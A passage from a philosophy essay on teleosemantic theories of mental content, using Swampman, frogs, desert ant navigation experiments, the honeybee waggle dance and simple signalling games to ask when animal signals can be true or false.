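If content depends on history, a creature without the right history has no content, however intelligently it behaves. Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman example illustrates this. Particles collide by accident and form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But none of Swampman's parts has a history of selection, so on the etiological theory they have no functions, and on standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs. On this view, a duplicate frog formed the same way would snap at flies and pellets like any other frog, but it could not be right or wrong about them.

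Many people find this hard to accept about Swampman, especially if he is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about such cases are not reliable. In 1700 it would have been natural to think that there could be water without H₂O, although, if water is H₂O, there could not. Teleosemantics is likewise a theory about what content turns out to be, not about what we imagine when we hear the word. Neander also pointed out that in nature nothing so intricately organised exists without a history of selection or design. We are used to inferring functions from complexity, and Swampman is a case where the inference fails. (Other teleosemanticists avoid the problem by giving up the etiological theory. Nanay, for example, says that a trait's function is what would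 contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever happened in the past. But that theory of function has been a target of heavy criticism.)

The comparison with water is only partly apt. People accepted that water is H₂O because its chemical structure explains how it behaves. The duplicate frog's tongue would move exactly as an ordinary frog's does, so history can't be what makes the tongue move at a given moment. History does explain why an ordinary frog's eye and tongue work together so well, and why its snap signals so often occur when there is something to eat. In the duplicate, this would be an astonishing coincidence. If content is supposed to explain this kind of success, it isn't so strange to deny that the duplicate has any content, at least until it has learned something. Many teleosemanticists think that learning can also give inner states functions, so Swampman might have beliefs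 soon after he appears.

### Birds that are all wrong

John Haugeland argued that biology can't provide the right kind of standard even for creatures that do have a history. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe his example. A species of bird lives among butterflies, some of which are poisonous, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved a detector that stops them from attacking yellow butterflies. Because of a limitation in how it works, an unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, although butterflies with this pattern are generally edible. All normal birds of the species avoid these striped butterflies.

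Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. We can call one bird abnormal by comparing it with the rest of its species, but we have nothing to compare the whole species with. Only the detector's normal operation could make yellow its target, and that operation includes responding to the stripes. In his view, we can say at most that the detector's design has a limitation or involves a compromise.

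Haugeland's argument seems to overlook the difference between what a detector does and what it spread by doing. His conclusion would follow if a detector's function were to do whatever it normally does, but on the etiological theory, normal behaviour and function can differ throughout a species, as they do in male hoverflies. The birds' detector spread because it kept them away from yellow butterflies, and so from poison. Its response to the stripes only made them miss meals, and a detector without this flaw would have served them at least as well. Millikan can therefore say that the signal represents something poisonous and is false whenever an edible striped butterfly causes it, in every bird and every generation. On Neander's theory, the signal would presumably represent yellow, and be false because the butterfly isn't yellow.

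Haugeland had another argument that does not depend on the flaw in the detector. He held that a creature represents an object only if it is in some sense committed to the object's behaving consistently. People can check a butterfly's colour by looking, by using a colorimeter or by analysing its cells, and if the results conflict, they conclude that something has gone wrong. The birds have no such commitment. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment may itself consist in functions, including functions that come from learning or culture, and that Haugeland never shows otherwise. One could also reply that he has only described what it takes to discover an error. The birds cannot find out that they are wrong about the stripes, but showing that they are not wrong would take a further argument.

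### Directed at flies, but saying nothing

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think it is a mistake to look for truth conditions in frogs at all. They defend *radical enactivism*, which treats cognition as skilled interaction with the environment and denies that its basic forms involve content. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they base their case on what they call the *hard problem of content*, which is to explain, using only scientifically respectable materials, how anything comes to represent the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or accurate.

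Hutto and Myin argue that covariation, like that of dark clouds with rain, cannot supply a standard of correctness. They accept that adding a function supplies one and explains how an animal's responses can go wrong, but they think it is a standard for responding to things, not for describing them. The frog's visual system has the function of getting the frog to strike at flies, and it can do this without describing anything as a fly. They also take up Fodor's point that whatever helped a frog's ancestors did so however we describe it, and Tyler Burge's claim that accuracy is not a biological function. They conclude that a naturalist has to give up the idea that basic minds have content.

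This leaves *Ur-intentionality*. The frog's response is directed at flies because of the history of such responses, and it can miss its target, but nothing in the frog is true or false.

Hutto's earlier paper, *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, is more moderate. There Hutto allowed that function gives a frog's inner states correctness conditions, but not truth conditions. He thought that a state with a truth condition has to present things under one description rather than another. His example is Farah, who agrees that her homework is due on 21 March but denies that it is due on the first day of spring, because she does not know that these are the same day. This dependence on descriptions is called *intensionality*. Nothing a frog does distinguishes "fly" from "edible bug" in this way. Its state would be correct or incorrect about something like a chance to eat, for which we have no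 exact words. This is close to giving the frog an accuracy condition without a truth condition, and it is less clear than Hutto and Myin suggest why one should also give up correctness.

Hutto and Myin think that humans do have contentful thoughts, because humans make claims and hold one another to them. They quote the philosopher Huw Price, who writes that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". If someone announces that there is a fly on the leaf and there isn't, the announcement is false even if it leads everyone to a good meal. Hutto and Myin think that biological functions cannot provide such a standard, because a response that reliably leads to a good meal has fully served its biological function.

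Price only partly supports Hutto and Myin. He distinguishes *e-representation*, which tracks the environment by covariation and similar relations, from *i-representation*, which depends on a state's role in reasoning or in some other cognitive system. Commenting on Hutto and Myin's summary of their view, Carl Sachs pointed out that Price counts both as representation. Hutto and Myin must either disagree with Price about the first kind or admit that Ur-intentionality involves it after all. Price's remark about language users supports the claim that assertion brings in a new standard, but it doesn't show that there was no representation before assertion.

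The account may also be circular. People have to think to learn a practice, so if thinking requires content, the practice can't be the source of content. Hutto and Myin answer that this thinking requires only Ur-intentionality, in which a creature's states are directed at things without representing them as being a certain way. This avoids the circularity, but they still have to explain how creatures with only Ur-intentionality began to make claims about things.

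### Truth-evaluability and intensionality

Mann and Pain object that Hutto and Myin have combined two requirements, that a state can be true or false and that it represents its object in one way rather than another. They illustrate the second with Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later he hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and is upset. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so Fred's two beliefs are true under the same conditions, but they affect him differently.

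The traditional explanation is that the beliefs differ in a second kind of content, the way they present the man. Mann and Pain prefer Millikan's explanation, that Fred has two separate mental structures for tracking one person and has not connected them. The beliefs differ because they use different structures, although their content is the same. If this works, even human beliefs don't need intensional content, and it would be unfair to demand it of a frog.

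They think that teleosemantics does meet the requirement of truth-evaluability. On Millikan's theory, the content of a signal is not just a natural covariation with a function added to it. The sender and receiver evolved together, and this fixes which state of the world each signal has to match for the receiver to do its job. Mann and Pain say that the snap signal is true when the frog sees a fly and false when it sees a shadow. It would even be true if the visual system misfired at a moment when a fly happened to be in the right place, which is how we treat a lucky guess. (Michael Rescorla doubts that this sort of matching amounts to truth.)

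The separation helps, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. "Twain" and "Clemens" name the same man, whereas the pellet fits "small dark moving thing" but not "fly" or "frog food". A theory that ignores ways of presenting things still has to choose between these three descriptions to say when the signal is true. Mann and Pain's own example depends on the choice, because a moving shadow isn't food, but on Neander's theory it may be near enough to a small dark moving thing for the signal to be true. So Hutto and Myin are partly right that functions leave it unclear how to describe what the frog represents. But that is a reason to think the frog's truth condition is somewhat indefinite, not that it has none.

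### The charge of a double standard

In *The given and the hard problem of content*, Salis (2022) reports Marcin Miłkowski's criticism that Hutto and Myin attack a theory hardly anyone holds. Miłkowski agrees that covariation isn't enough for content, since covariation always runs both ways and representation need not. If a tree's rings covary with its age, its age also covaries with its rings. But teleosemanticists never relied on covariation alone. On Dretske's theory, a state with the function of indicating a fly keeps that function when there is no fly. It then fails to indicate a fly, and anyone who relied on it would be in error. Miłkowski thinks this already solves the hard problem, whatever other difficulties the theory has.

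Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of applying a double standard to minds and language. They reject content in basic minds because no naturalistic explanation of it satisfies them, but they accept content in sentences without having explained it naturalistically there either. He argues that to be consistent, they would have to either accept mental representation or deny that even language has meaning.

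Hutto and Myin answer that the problem is impossible to solve only for those who limit themselves to covariation, structural similarity and biological function. They also draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience, and they do not try to reduce social norms to anything simpler. This shows that their position is consistent, but it does not yet explain content, and teleosemanticists could use the same sciences. Mann and Pain's reply to Haugeland applies here too, since the norms of a practice may consist in functions the practice acquired through cultural selection.

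A review of Hutto and Myin's earlier book, *Radicalizing Enactivism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar complaint. The reviewer finds the book's criticism of other theories largely compelling, but is surprised that Hutto and Myin, who demand so much of their opponents, explain comparatively little about how language and shared practices make content possible. The reviewer also doubts that radical enactivists can account for illusions. If perception has no content, it is hard to say what distinguishes seeing a thing correctly from seeing it incorrectly, in adult humans as well as in frogs.

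### Is the dispute only about words?

Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan that the frog's visual system and tongue evolved together, that the signal between them has a function, and that something goes wrong when the frog snaps at a shadow. Millikan calls the signal false, while Hutto and Myin say that a directed response has missed its target. Mann and Pain worry that this difference is only verbal. They think that Hutto and Myin make it substantive by requiring content to be intensional, but they argue that this requirement is misplaced. Without it, the difference may again be only verbal.

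Hutto and Myin argue instead that the abilities of basic minds can be explained in full without content. Mann and Pain disagree, since they think a signal's truth or falsity explains why the receiver succeeds or fails. In the case of the pellet, Hutto and Myin's view seems stronger. The frog stayed hungry because it snapped at something that wasn't food, and calling the signal false adds about as little as calling the chicken's belief true.

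Hutto and Myin may have more trouble explaining *where* the frog snaps. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres from the eye end in four layers in the brain, which form aligned, continuous maps of the retina. Suppose an injury shifted these maps, so that a frog struck ten degrees to the left of every fly. We would explain this pattern of misses by saying that each signal represented the fly as ten degrees too far to the left. Every content in the table allows for this error, because each includes a location, and the error can be larger or smaller. Hutto and Myin could say instead that the frog's response was directed ten degrees to the left of the fly. But then the response has a direction that we can compare with the fly's actual position, and it is hard to see how this differs from having an accuracy condition.

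## Desert ants: a wrong estimate of the way home

A desert ant that has found food usually can't see its nest, which is a small hole in open ground. Ronacher (2020), in *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, reports that ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* make foraging trips of up to 1200 metres and then take a direct route home instead of retracing their steps. Something inside the ant must guide it home, as the sight of the fly guides the frog's strike, and if that something is wrong, the ant may end up in the wrong place.

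### Path integration, and a robot that does without it

The ants find their way by *path integration*, which means keeping a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest. To update the estimate, an ant needs the direction and length of each stretch it walks. It gets the direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. If we write each stretch as (metres east, metres north), its position relative to the nest is

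(30, 0) + (0, 40) = (30, 40).

The way home is the reverse, (−30, −40), or 30 metres west and 40 metres south. The straight-line distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, in a direction about 37 degrees west of due south. As the ant runs home, it keeps adding each stretch to the total, and when the total reaches (0, 0) it stops running straight and starts to search. Its nervous system need not use these coordinates. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes the ant as summing path segments in an approximately trigonometric way.

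Now suppose someone picks up the ant at the end of its outward journey and puts it down 20 metres further east. Since it hasn't walked those 20 metres, its estimate stays the same. It should go 30 metres west and 40 metres south, and search 20 metres east of the real nest. Researchers routinely use this effect. When they release ants in a distant field, the ants set off towards where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them.

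A machine can reach a goal without any such estimate. Female crickets find males by their song, and in the 1990s the roboticist Barbara Webb built a small wheeled robot that found a loudspeaker in much the same way. A cricket has an ear on each foreleg, connected by an air tube inside the body, so sound reaches each eardrum from both outside and inside. At the pitch of the song, the two waves combine so that the ear nearer the singer vibrates more. Webb imitated this with microphones and a circuit. Each side had a model neuron that fired sooner when its input was stronger, and the robot turned towards the side that fired first. It moved on, listened and turned again until it reached the loudspeaker.

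If someone carries the robot across the room, it approaches the loudspeaker from its new position, but if the loudspeaker is switched off, the robot has nothing to steer by. One could say that the difference between its two sides represents the direction of the sound, but this difference disappears when the sound stops. An ant's estimate lasts much longer. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, cite evidence that ants can remember the distance to the nest for up to four days.

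### Stilts and stumps

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested a 1904 suggestion that ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away. They then caught ants at the feeder and either lengthened their legs with stilts, by gluing on pig bristles, or shortened them to stumps, by cutting off the lower part of each leg. They gave each ant some food to carry home and placed the ant in a second, longer channel parallel to the first. An ant in such a channel runs steadily until it has covered what would normally be the distance home, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth. The researchers took the middle of the first six turning points as the place where the ant was searching for its nest.

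The researchers then put the ants back in the nest. On a later day, the ants walked out to the feeder on their altered legs, and the researchers tested them again. The table gives the median distance at which each group of 25 ants searched.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder, before the return | Altered for both journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal (never altered) | 10.20 m | |

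Injury can't explain the first column, because it might make an ant stop early but is unlikely to make it run five metres too far. The ants weren't walking for a fixed time either, because those on stilts were slightly slower than normal ants and would have covered less ground in the same time. The second column shows that ants can get home on stilts or stumps if they also walked out on them.

"Step counter" is only a rough description of the mechanism, though. The same researchers filmed other ants to measure their strides, and calculated that ants on stilts should run 31.5 per cent too far and ants on stumps should stop 27.7 per cent short. The actual errors were 50 and 44 per cent. Normal ants took about 924 strides before searching, ants on stilts 1066 and ants on stumps 727, whereas an ant that only counted strides would have taken the same number each time. *Estimation of homing distance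 in desert ants* adds that the mechanism takes account of the length of strides as well as their number, since strides vary with an ant's speed and load. It evidently does not allow for a sudden change in leg length.

### Strides or metres?

Whether the ant on stilts was wrong about anything depends on what its inner state represented, which could be any of several things. Suppose a simplified ant has a normal stride of 1 centimetre and a stride of 1.5 centimetres on stilts. Its inner state goes up by one for each stride away from the nest and down by one for each stride back. At the feeder the state is 1000. Walking back on stilts, the ant reaches the 10-metre mark, where the nest should be, after 667 strides. The state is then 333, so the ant keeps going until the state reaches zero, at 15 metres.

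| What the state represents | When the ant sets off (1000) | At the 10-metre mark (333) |
|---|---|---|
| Strides taken out minus strides taken back | Correct | Correct |
| Strides to the nest on its present legs | Wrong, it is 667 strides away | Wrong, it is 0 strides away |
| Distance to the nest, in centimetres | Correct, it is 10 metres away | Wrong by 3.3 metres |

In the first row, the ant's record stays accurate but no longer leads it home, like a rat's correct memory of where food was yesterday. In the second, the estimate becomes wrong when the researchers glue on the bristles, although nothing changes in the ant's nervous system. In the third, the estimate is correct at the start and gets worse with every stride, because the ant subtracts only 1 cm for every 1.5 cm it walks.

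The theories of content from the earlier cases don't settle this by themselves. Success semantics seems to favour the second row, since the run will succeed only if the nest is 1000 of the ant's present strides away. The history of the species helps less. Ants' legs don't normally change length mid-trip, so all three contents would have been correct on the journeys that got the ant's ancestors home.

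In *The Meaning of Meaning in Insect Navigation Research*, Dhein (2021) looks at how researchers decide that an ant's state has content. According to Dhein, they attribute content to a process if it reliably achieves a difficult goal, and a goal is difficult if few of the things the process could do would achieve it. Almost any step gives an ant's foot a grip on the ground, so nobody thinks the foot needs information to do this. But a distance recorder can be in many states, and only a few of them will get the ant home from a given place. Dhein considers the stilts a clever test because the recorder works exactly as it should while the ant misses its nest. The experiment also led the researchers to describe the content more specifically, as "some parameter associated with rhythmic leg movement in walking" rather than distance travelled.

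This last step is open to question. A mercury thermometer measures temperature by the length of a column of mercury, but it doesn't follow that its readings are about mercury. Similarly, an ant might measure distance by its leg movements without representing those movements. Dhein doesn't claim to settle this sort of question and points out that researchers can make progress without doing so.

The best evidence about distance comes from ants that walk over hills. Wohlgemuth, Ronacher and Wehner, in *Distance estimation in the third dimension in desert ants*, found that these ants later searched at the ground distance, as measured on a map, rather than the longer distance they had walked. In one experiment that Ronacher describes, the ants walked 10 metres over hills to cover 6 metres of ground. The experimenters disabled the hairs they suspected the ants used to sense slopes, and then tested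 the ants in a flat channel. The ants still searched at 5 metres or less.

A displacement experiment confirmed this in two dimensions. The ants' route included a right-angled bend and a steep hill, so an ant that mistook walking distance for ground distance would also get the direction home wrong. In the earlier example, if hills stretched the 30 metres east into a 40-metre walk, an ant that ignored the slopes would head 45 degrees west of south instead of 37. *Foraging Ants Aren't Confused by a Climb* reports that the researchers carried the ants to a flat field and traced their paths on a painted grid. Ants that had climbed the hill set off at the same angle as ants that had walked the same ground distance on the flat, and at a quite different angle from ants that had walked the climbers' full distance on the flat.

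So strides on a slope count for less, and the obvious reason is that they cover less horizontal distance. This fits the third row much better than the first. It could also fit the second row, if the state represents strides on level ground.

Other evidence suggests that the ant has no single estimate in metres. Ants of one *Cataglyphis* species sometimes carry their nest mates from one nest to another, and a carried ant takes no strides. Pfeffer and Wittlinger (2016), in *Optic flow odometry operates independently of stride integration in carried ants*, showed that a carried ant can still measure the journey from optic flow, the movement of the image of the ground across its eyes. After a 10-metre ride, carried ants eventually searched about 10 metres back towards the nest they had come from. But when the researchers covered the lower half of the ants' eyes after the ride, so that they had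 only their strides to measure the way back, the ants searched around the place of release. If they had stored the distance in a form that any of their systems could use, they should have been able to measure it out in strides.

Wolf and colleagues also found two separate memories in ants that walked. Ants that walked out normally but returned with the lower half of their eyes covered searched at about 6 metres. When the researchers uncovered their eyes at the first turn, the ants set off again and searched near 16 metres, as if a second store of distance had become available. Wolf and colleagues note that the two memories need not use the same "currency". Both could still represent distance, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature. But having two memories that may use different currencies makes it harder to say that the ant as a whole has one estimate that is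 correct or incorrect.

The results from ants that made both journeys on altered legs don't show whether the estimate is in strides or metres, because any of the three contents would have got them home. A better test would be to put an ant on stilts at the feeder, let it walk for a while over patterned ground, where it could detect from optic flow that each stride now takes it further, and then have it go home over plain ground. If it searched at 10 metres instead of 15, it would be treating its strides as evidence about distance and correcting its estimate when they proved misleading. If it still ran 15 metres, there would be less reason to credit it with an estimate in metres. The results with carried ants make the second outcome seem more likely.

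### Burge's line between registering and perceiving

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that path integration requires representation in a full sense. On his view, a brain represents part of the world if processes in the brain share that part's structure and the animal uses this correspondence to act. The ant's movements add up to a position, and something in its nervous system adds up in the same way. For this to work, the ant must store the running total in a form that it can read, change and later use to set a course. Two ants that reached the same place by different routes will take the same course home, so the total explains their behaviour, not any particular series of steps or sights.

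The philosopher Tyler Burge requires more. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering information about it, and holds that perceiving requires *perceptual constancy*. Adams and Maher explain this with a square table in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. As you walk round the table, the image on your retina keeps changing, and each image could have come from a table of some other shape. Yet you still see one table with one shape. Your visual system achieves this automatically by favouring the causes most likely in our environment, so you don't have to reason about it or know how it works.

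A perception of this kind has an accuracy condition, but on Burge's view it is not a proposition. It picks out a particular thing, presents it as square, and is accurate if that thing is square. The perceiver doesn't need a concept that could also appear in a general thought, such as "all squares have four sides". Burge can therefore say that many animals perceive things accurately or inaccurately without having beliefs.

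Burge allows that we could assign accuracy conditions to simpler states too, but objects that they would explain nothing. We could call the robot cricket's left-hand signal accurate when the sound comes from the left, but the microphones and circuit already explain every turn it makes. Burge thinks appealing to biological function doesn't help, because accuracy and usefulness are different. An animal that flees from many harmless shadows may live longer than one that waits to be sure.

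Burge would probably classify the ant's estimate with the robot's signal. Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge* quotes Burge's book as saying of a honeybee's visual state in flight that nothing in the explanation of it needs "to take it as representing". A similar explanation seems to work for the ant on stilts. Leg movements on the way out add to a total, leg movements on the way back subtract from it, and longer legs cover more ground with each step. We can predict the overshoot from this without referring to accuracy.

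The ants' behavior on hills is harder for Burge to explain. Their leg movements differ between a hilly route and a flat one, but their estimate stays the same if the ground distance is the same. This is at least very like a constancy, because the ants respond stably to one feature of their surroundings despite large changes in what reaches their senses. Burge could reply that this is only an automatic correction for slope, but the process that keeps the table looking square is also automatic. Nobody yet knows how the ants make the correction, and Ronacher lists several plausible mechanisms that experiments have ruled out.

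A better reply for Burge is that the ant doesn't perceive its nest at all during the journey. But this reply faces a problem that Schwarz raises using jumping spiders, which often lose sight of their prey while taking a roundabout route to it. We would naturally say that the spider still represents where the prey is. Burge has to count this as perception, though the spider can't see the prey, because he gives such animals no other way of representing things. The ant is an even clearer example, since its nest is out of sight for almost the whole trip. Schwarz also thinks that Burge simply stipulates that content requires constancy. By that standard, most smells and feelings of warmth have no content, although we would naturally say that something can feel warmer than it is.

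Adams and Maher accept that mere sensory responses don't represent anything, but deny that constancy turns a response into a representation. They argue that if a simple response to light isn't a representation, neither is a more complicated response that stays the same while the light varies. Like Haugeland, whose work they draw on, they think representation requires something more, so their argument doesn't support the view that the ant represents anything.

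Lauren Olin similarly objects that Burge has not established the distinction between perception and mere sensation. Some constancies may depend on features of the stimulation that don't change. For example, when the light on two neighbouring surfaces changes, the ratio between the eye's responses to them can stay nearly the same. A visual system that responded to this ratio would have a kind of colour constancy without estimating the colour of either surface. We could then explain the constancy without mentioning accuracy, just as Burge says we can explain simpler states.

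This objection seems right, so it may be better to ask what accuracy explains in each case than to look for constancy. Accuracy explains very little about the robot cricket but rather more about the ant. Carrying an ant 20 metres to one side and gluing bristles to its legs have nothing in common physically, but in both cases the ant starts to search when its estimate puts the nest close by, and the nest is somewhere else. An explanation in terms of strides and skylight could cover each case separately, but it would leave out what the mistakes have in common. There is therefore a good case that the ant's estimate has an accuracy condition, and that its accuracy comes in degrees, since searching 5 metres from the nest is a smaller error than searching 20 metres away.

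## The honeybee dance: signals that can be false

An ant's estimate of the way home guides only that ant, but a honeybee that finds food can share the location with others. After returning to the hive, it may perform a *waggle dance*, and some of the bees that follow the dance fly out to look for food they have never visited. The dancer is the sender of a signal, and the bees that fly out, called recruits, are the receivers. In the frog, sender and receiver were parts of one nervous system, but here the signal passes between animals, so researchers can film a dance, work out the location it indicates, check whether there is food there and see where the recruits go.

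### Decoding a dance

The dancer runs forward over the comb while waggling its body from side to side, then circles back to where it started and repeats the run. The comb is vertical and the hive is dark, so the dancer can't point directly at the food. Instead, as *Machine learning reveals the waggle drift’s role in the honey bee dance* explains, straight up on the comb stands for the compass direction of the sun. A run 40 degrees clockwise from straight up indicates food 40 degrees clockwise from the sun. The longer the waggling lasts, the farther away the food is. *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances* adds that bees dancing for a richer source return to the start faster, so they waggle more often.

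Suppose it is noon in Europe and the sun is due south, at a compass bearing of 180 degrees. A bee waggles for one second at 40 degrees clockwise from straight up. The food is then at a bearing of 180 + 40 = 220 degrees, roughly south-west. For the distance, we can use a formula from *Do honey bee (Apis mellifera) foragers recruit their nestmates to native forbs*, which researchers obtained by training bees to visit feeders at known distances:

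distance in metres = 823.7 × (seconds of waggling) − 226.6.

One second of waggling indicates a distance of about 597 metres, which puts the food 384 metres west and 457 metres south of the hive. Once the sun has moved 40 degrees further west, a bee coming back from the same flowers should waggle straight up.

Real dances are much less exact than this. *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* argues that the relation between duration and distance is not linear. Bees also differ from one another. Roger Schürch analysed 859 dances by 85 bees in *Proceedings of the 2019 American Bee Research Conference* and found so much variation between individuals that a statistically significant difference between two formulas relating duration to distance did not matter biologically.

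The directions that dances indicate vary too. According to the science news service idw, a dance for food about 100 metres away can be off by around 30 degrees, which would put a recruit some 50 metres from the food. But Rachel Stentiford and colleagues tracked individual bees by drone in 2026 and found that bees on familiar routes strayed by only a few degrees, so the dancer knows the way better than its dance indicates. Some of the imprecision may depend on the audience, since UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing is Better with the Right Audience* reports that dances become less precise when few bees are watching or the bees nearby aren't interested.

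### Following the recruits

People can decode the dance, but this doesn't prove that bees do. Recruits might leave the hive because of the excitement and then find the food by smell. *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* (Riley, Greggers and colleagues, 2005) tested this by fitting recruits with small transponders and tracking them by radar. The recruits flew fairly straight to the area that the dance indicated and then began to search. Some recruits were carried away from the hive before being released. They flew in the direction the dance had indicated and searched where there was no food, so the smell of food could not have drawn them there.

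The displaced bees failed to find the food, but the dance they had followed was true. It indicated a place relative to the hive, and the food was there. A dance would be false if someone had removed the feeder after the dancer's last visit. The dancer and the recruit might then both do everything right, and the recruit would still find nothing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, found that recruits moved away from the hive before their flight can still head towards the food a dance indicated. They trained dancers to visit an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60 degrees. They then caught recruits leaving the hive and released them either at the hive or at one of five other places in territory the bees already knew. If the dance gave recruits only a distance and direction to fly, the displaced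 bees should have flown 384 metres at 60 degrees and searched there. They started out in roughly that direction, but many then turned towards the real feeder. In every displaced group, more than half the bees made at least one sustained run towards it, compared with 82 per cent of the bees released at the hive. The researchers concluded that a dance gives a recruit both a distance and direction to fly and a location that it can approach from anywhere it knows.

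One reason for caution is the control group, which consisted of recruits from a distant hive who didn't know the area. None of them made a run towards the feeder from one release site, but 38 per cent did from another, even though they had no way of knowing where it was. Another reason is that three of the five sites where the researchers released displaced bees were east of the feeder, and the hive was west of it, so a bee that turned west for home from one of those sites would at first have got closer to the food. The researchers left out each bee's final straight flight home, but a bee might have turned homewards before that.

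Talk of two messages may also be misleading, because the dance's movements are the same either way. A recruit that remembers the area around the hive could work out where a flight of 384 metres at 60 degrees would end, so there may be only one message, which the recruit can use in two ways.

A newer experiment suggests that recruits draw on their memories in another way. In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) used dancers that had flown along a gravel road to reach their feeder. All 21 recruits released at the hive began with a straight flight, as did 19 of 24 released beside a similar road and 12 of 21 released on open grassland. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but the bees beside the road searched along it, while those on the grassland mostly stayed near where they started. Recruits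 from elsewhere showed no tendency to follow the roads, so this was probably not a habit that all bees have. A dance does not indicate roads, but if the researchers are right, the recruit remembers what lies in the direction the dance indicates and expects to see it, and this expectation can be wrong even when the dance is accurate.

### A report and a command in one

Millikan holds that the dance is both a report of where the nectar is and a command to go there. She calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about her work, explain how this follows from her theory. The dance is a command because its function is to get recruits to fly to a certain place. In the past, recruits that did so got nectar only because there was nectar in the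 place that corresponded to the dance. The content of the report is that this condition holds. The dance therefore has both directions of fit. The report is false if there is no nectar there, and the command is not carried out if the recruits stay at home.

Recruits' success also depends on conditions that the dance does not report. They couldn't reach the nectar without oxygen, for example, but a dance is not a report about oxygen. According to Millikan, this is because dances vary with the location of nectar according to a *mapping rule*, and no such rule connects them with oxygen. If the dancer turns its run by 10 degrees, the indicated place moves 10 degrees around the hive. The mapping rule also helps with González de Prado Salas's frog, which was more likely to catch insects in the Northern Hemisphere. The frog's signals vary with the insect's position in front of it, not with the hemisphere.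 The rule is less helpful for deciding whether a dance represents the location of nectar or of flowers, because the two are nearly always in the same place.

The mapping rule gives even a new dance a truth condition. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, imagines that no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees from the vertical. If one did, its dance would still indicate a direction 84 degrees from the sun, because the same rule would apply to it.

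Shea doubts, however, that the existence of a mapping explains anything by itself. Four dances can be paired with four patches of flowers in 24 ways, and none of these pairings is mathematically better than the others. One stands out only because recruits have found nectar by acting in accordance with it. Shea therefore thinks that biological function alone fixes content in Millikan's theory. This correction seems right, and it fits Millikan's approach, since she also appeals to the evolutionary history of bees to say which mapping rule matters.

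### Rescorla's objection

Michael Rescorla accepts that dances correspond to locations and that bees use this correspondence, but he denies that this gives dances truth conditions. As Ryder and colleagues present his argument, Millikan introduces representations as part of a scientific theory, so they have to help explain something. Psychologists need truth conditions to explain what people do, but Rescorla thinks we can explain what bees do by saying only that a run at a certain angle leads recruits to fly at that angle to the sun, and that there is usually food in that direction. Mann and Pain quote him as saying that the burden of proof is on those who think a working correspondence is enough for truth conditions.

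Millikan replies that Rescorla is holding her to a standard he hasn't stated. He wants her to show that truth conditions explain the behaviour of bees in the way they explain the behaviour of people, but she says he gives no non-circular account of what they explain in people. On her own account, truth conditions explain how an animal's behaviour comes to fit its surroundings and allow for signals that fail to match the world, and she asks what else they are supposed to do.

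Mann and Pain defend Millikan by distinguishing signals from cues. Tree rings are a cue to a tree's age. A forester can misread them, but the rings themselves can't be false, because trees didn't evolve to produce them for foresters to read. Honeybees, however, evolved both to produce dances for other bees to use and to respond to those dances. As with the frog's signal, this shared history determines what each dance ought to match. Mann and Pain think a dance needs nothing more to have a truth condition, and that critics who disagree should say what else is required.

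That demand is fair, but Rescorla could meet it. In people, one belief helps to explain many different actions, as Anna's belief about the cookies did, because it combines with other beliefs and desires. If a dance only set the direction and distance of a recruit's flight, it would have no comparable role, and Rescorla's simpler explanation would be enough. But if displaced recruits do set a course for the food from places where the flying instruction is useless, they are combining information from the dance with what they know about the landscape. The location that the dance indicates then explains several different flights. This is more than Rescorla's explanation allows for, though the bees would not be reasoning as Anna does.

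### How signals get meaning in a simple game

Signals can have meaning even if no one has first used a language to agree on what they mean. The philosopher David Lewis showed this in 1969, using what are now called *signalling games*. Brian Skyrms later studied how such signals could arise through evolution or simple learning, without the players understanding what they are doing.

Suppose there is nectar either north or south of a hive, with equal probability. The sender knows which and makes one of two signals, A or B. The receiver observes only the signal and flies north or south. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver finds the nectar and 0 if not. The sender has four possible strategies: to use A for north and B for south, to do the reverse, to use A for both or to use B for both. The receiver also has four, so there are 16 combinations. Two of them always succeed:

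- The sender uses A for north and B for south, and the receiver flies north on A and south on B.
- The sender uses B for north and A for south, and the receiver flies north on B and south on A.

Another two combinations always fail, because the receiver flies the wrong way every time, and the other 12 succeed half the time.

The players can arrive at one of the perfect combinations by trial and error. Let every choice start with a weight of 1, and let each success add 1 to the weights of the choices that led to it. Suppose that in the first round the nectar is in the north, the sender happens to make signal A and the receiver happens to fly north. From then on, the sender will use A for north with probability 2/3, and the receiver will respond to A by flying north with probability 2/3. The next time the nectar is in the north, the chance of success is

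(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 per cent.

When the nectar is in the south, the chance of success has fallen to

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

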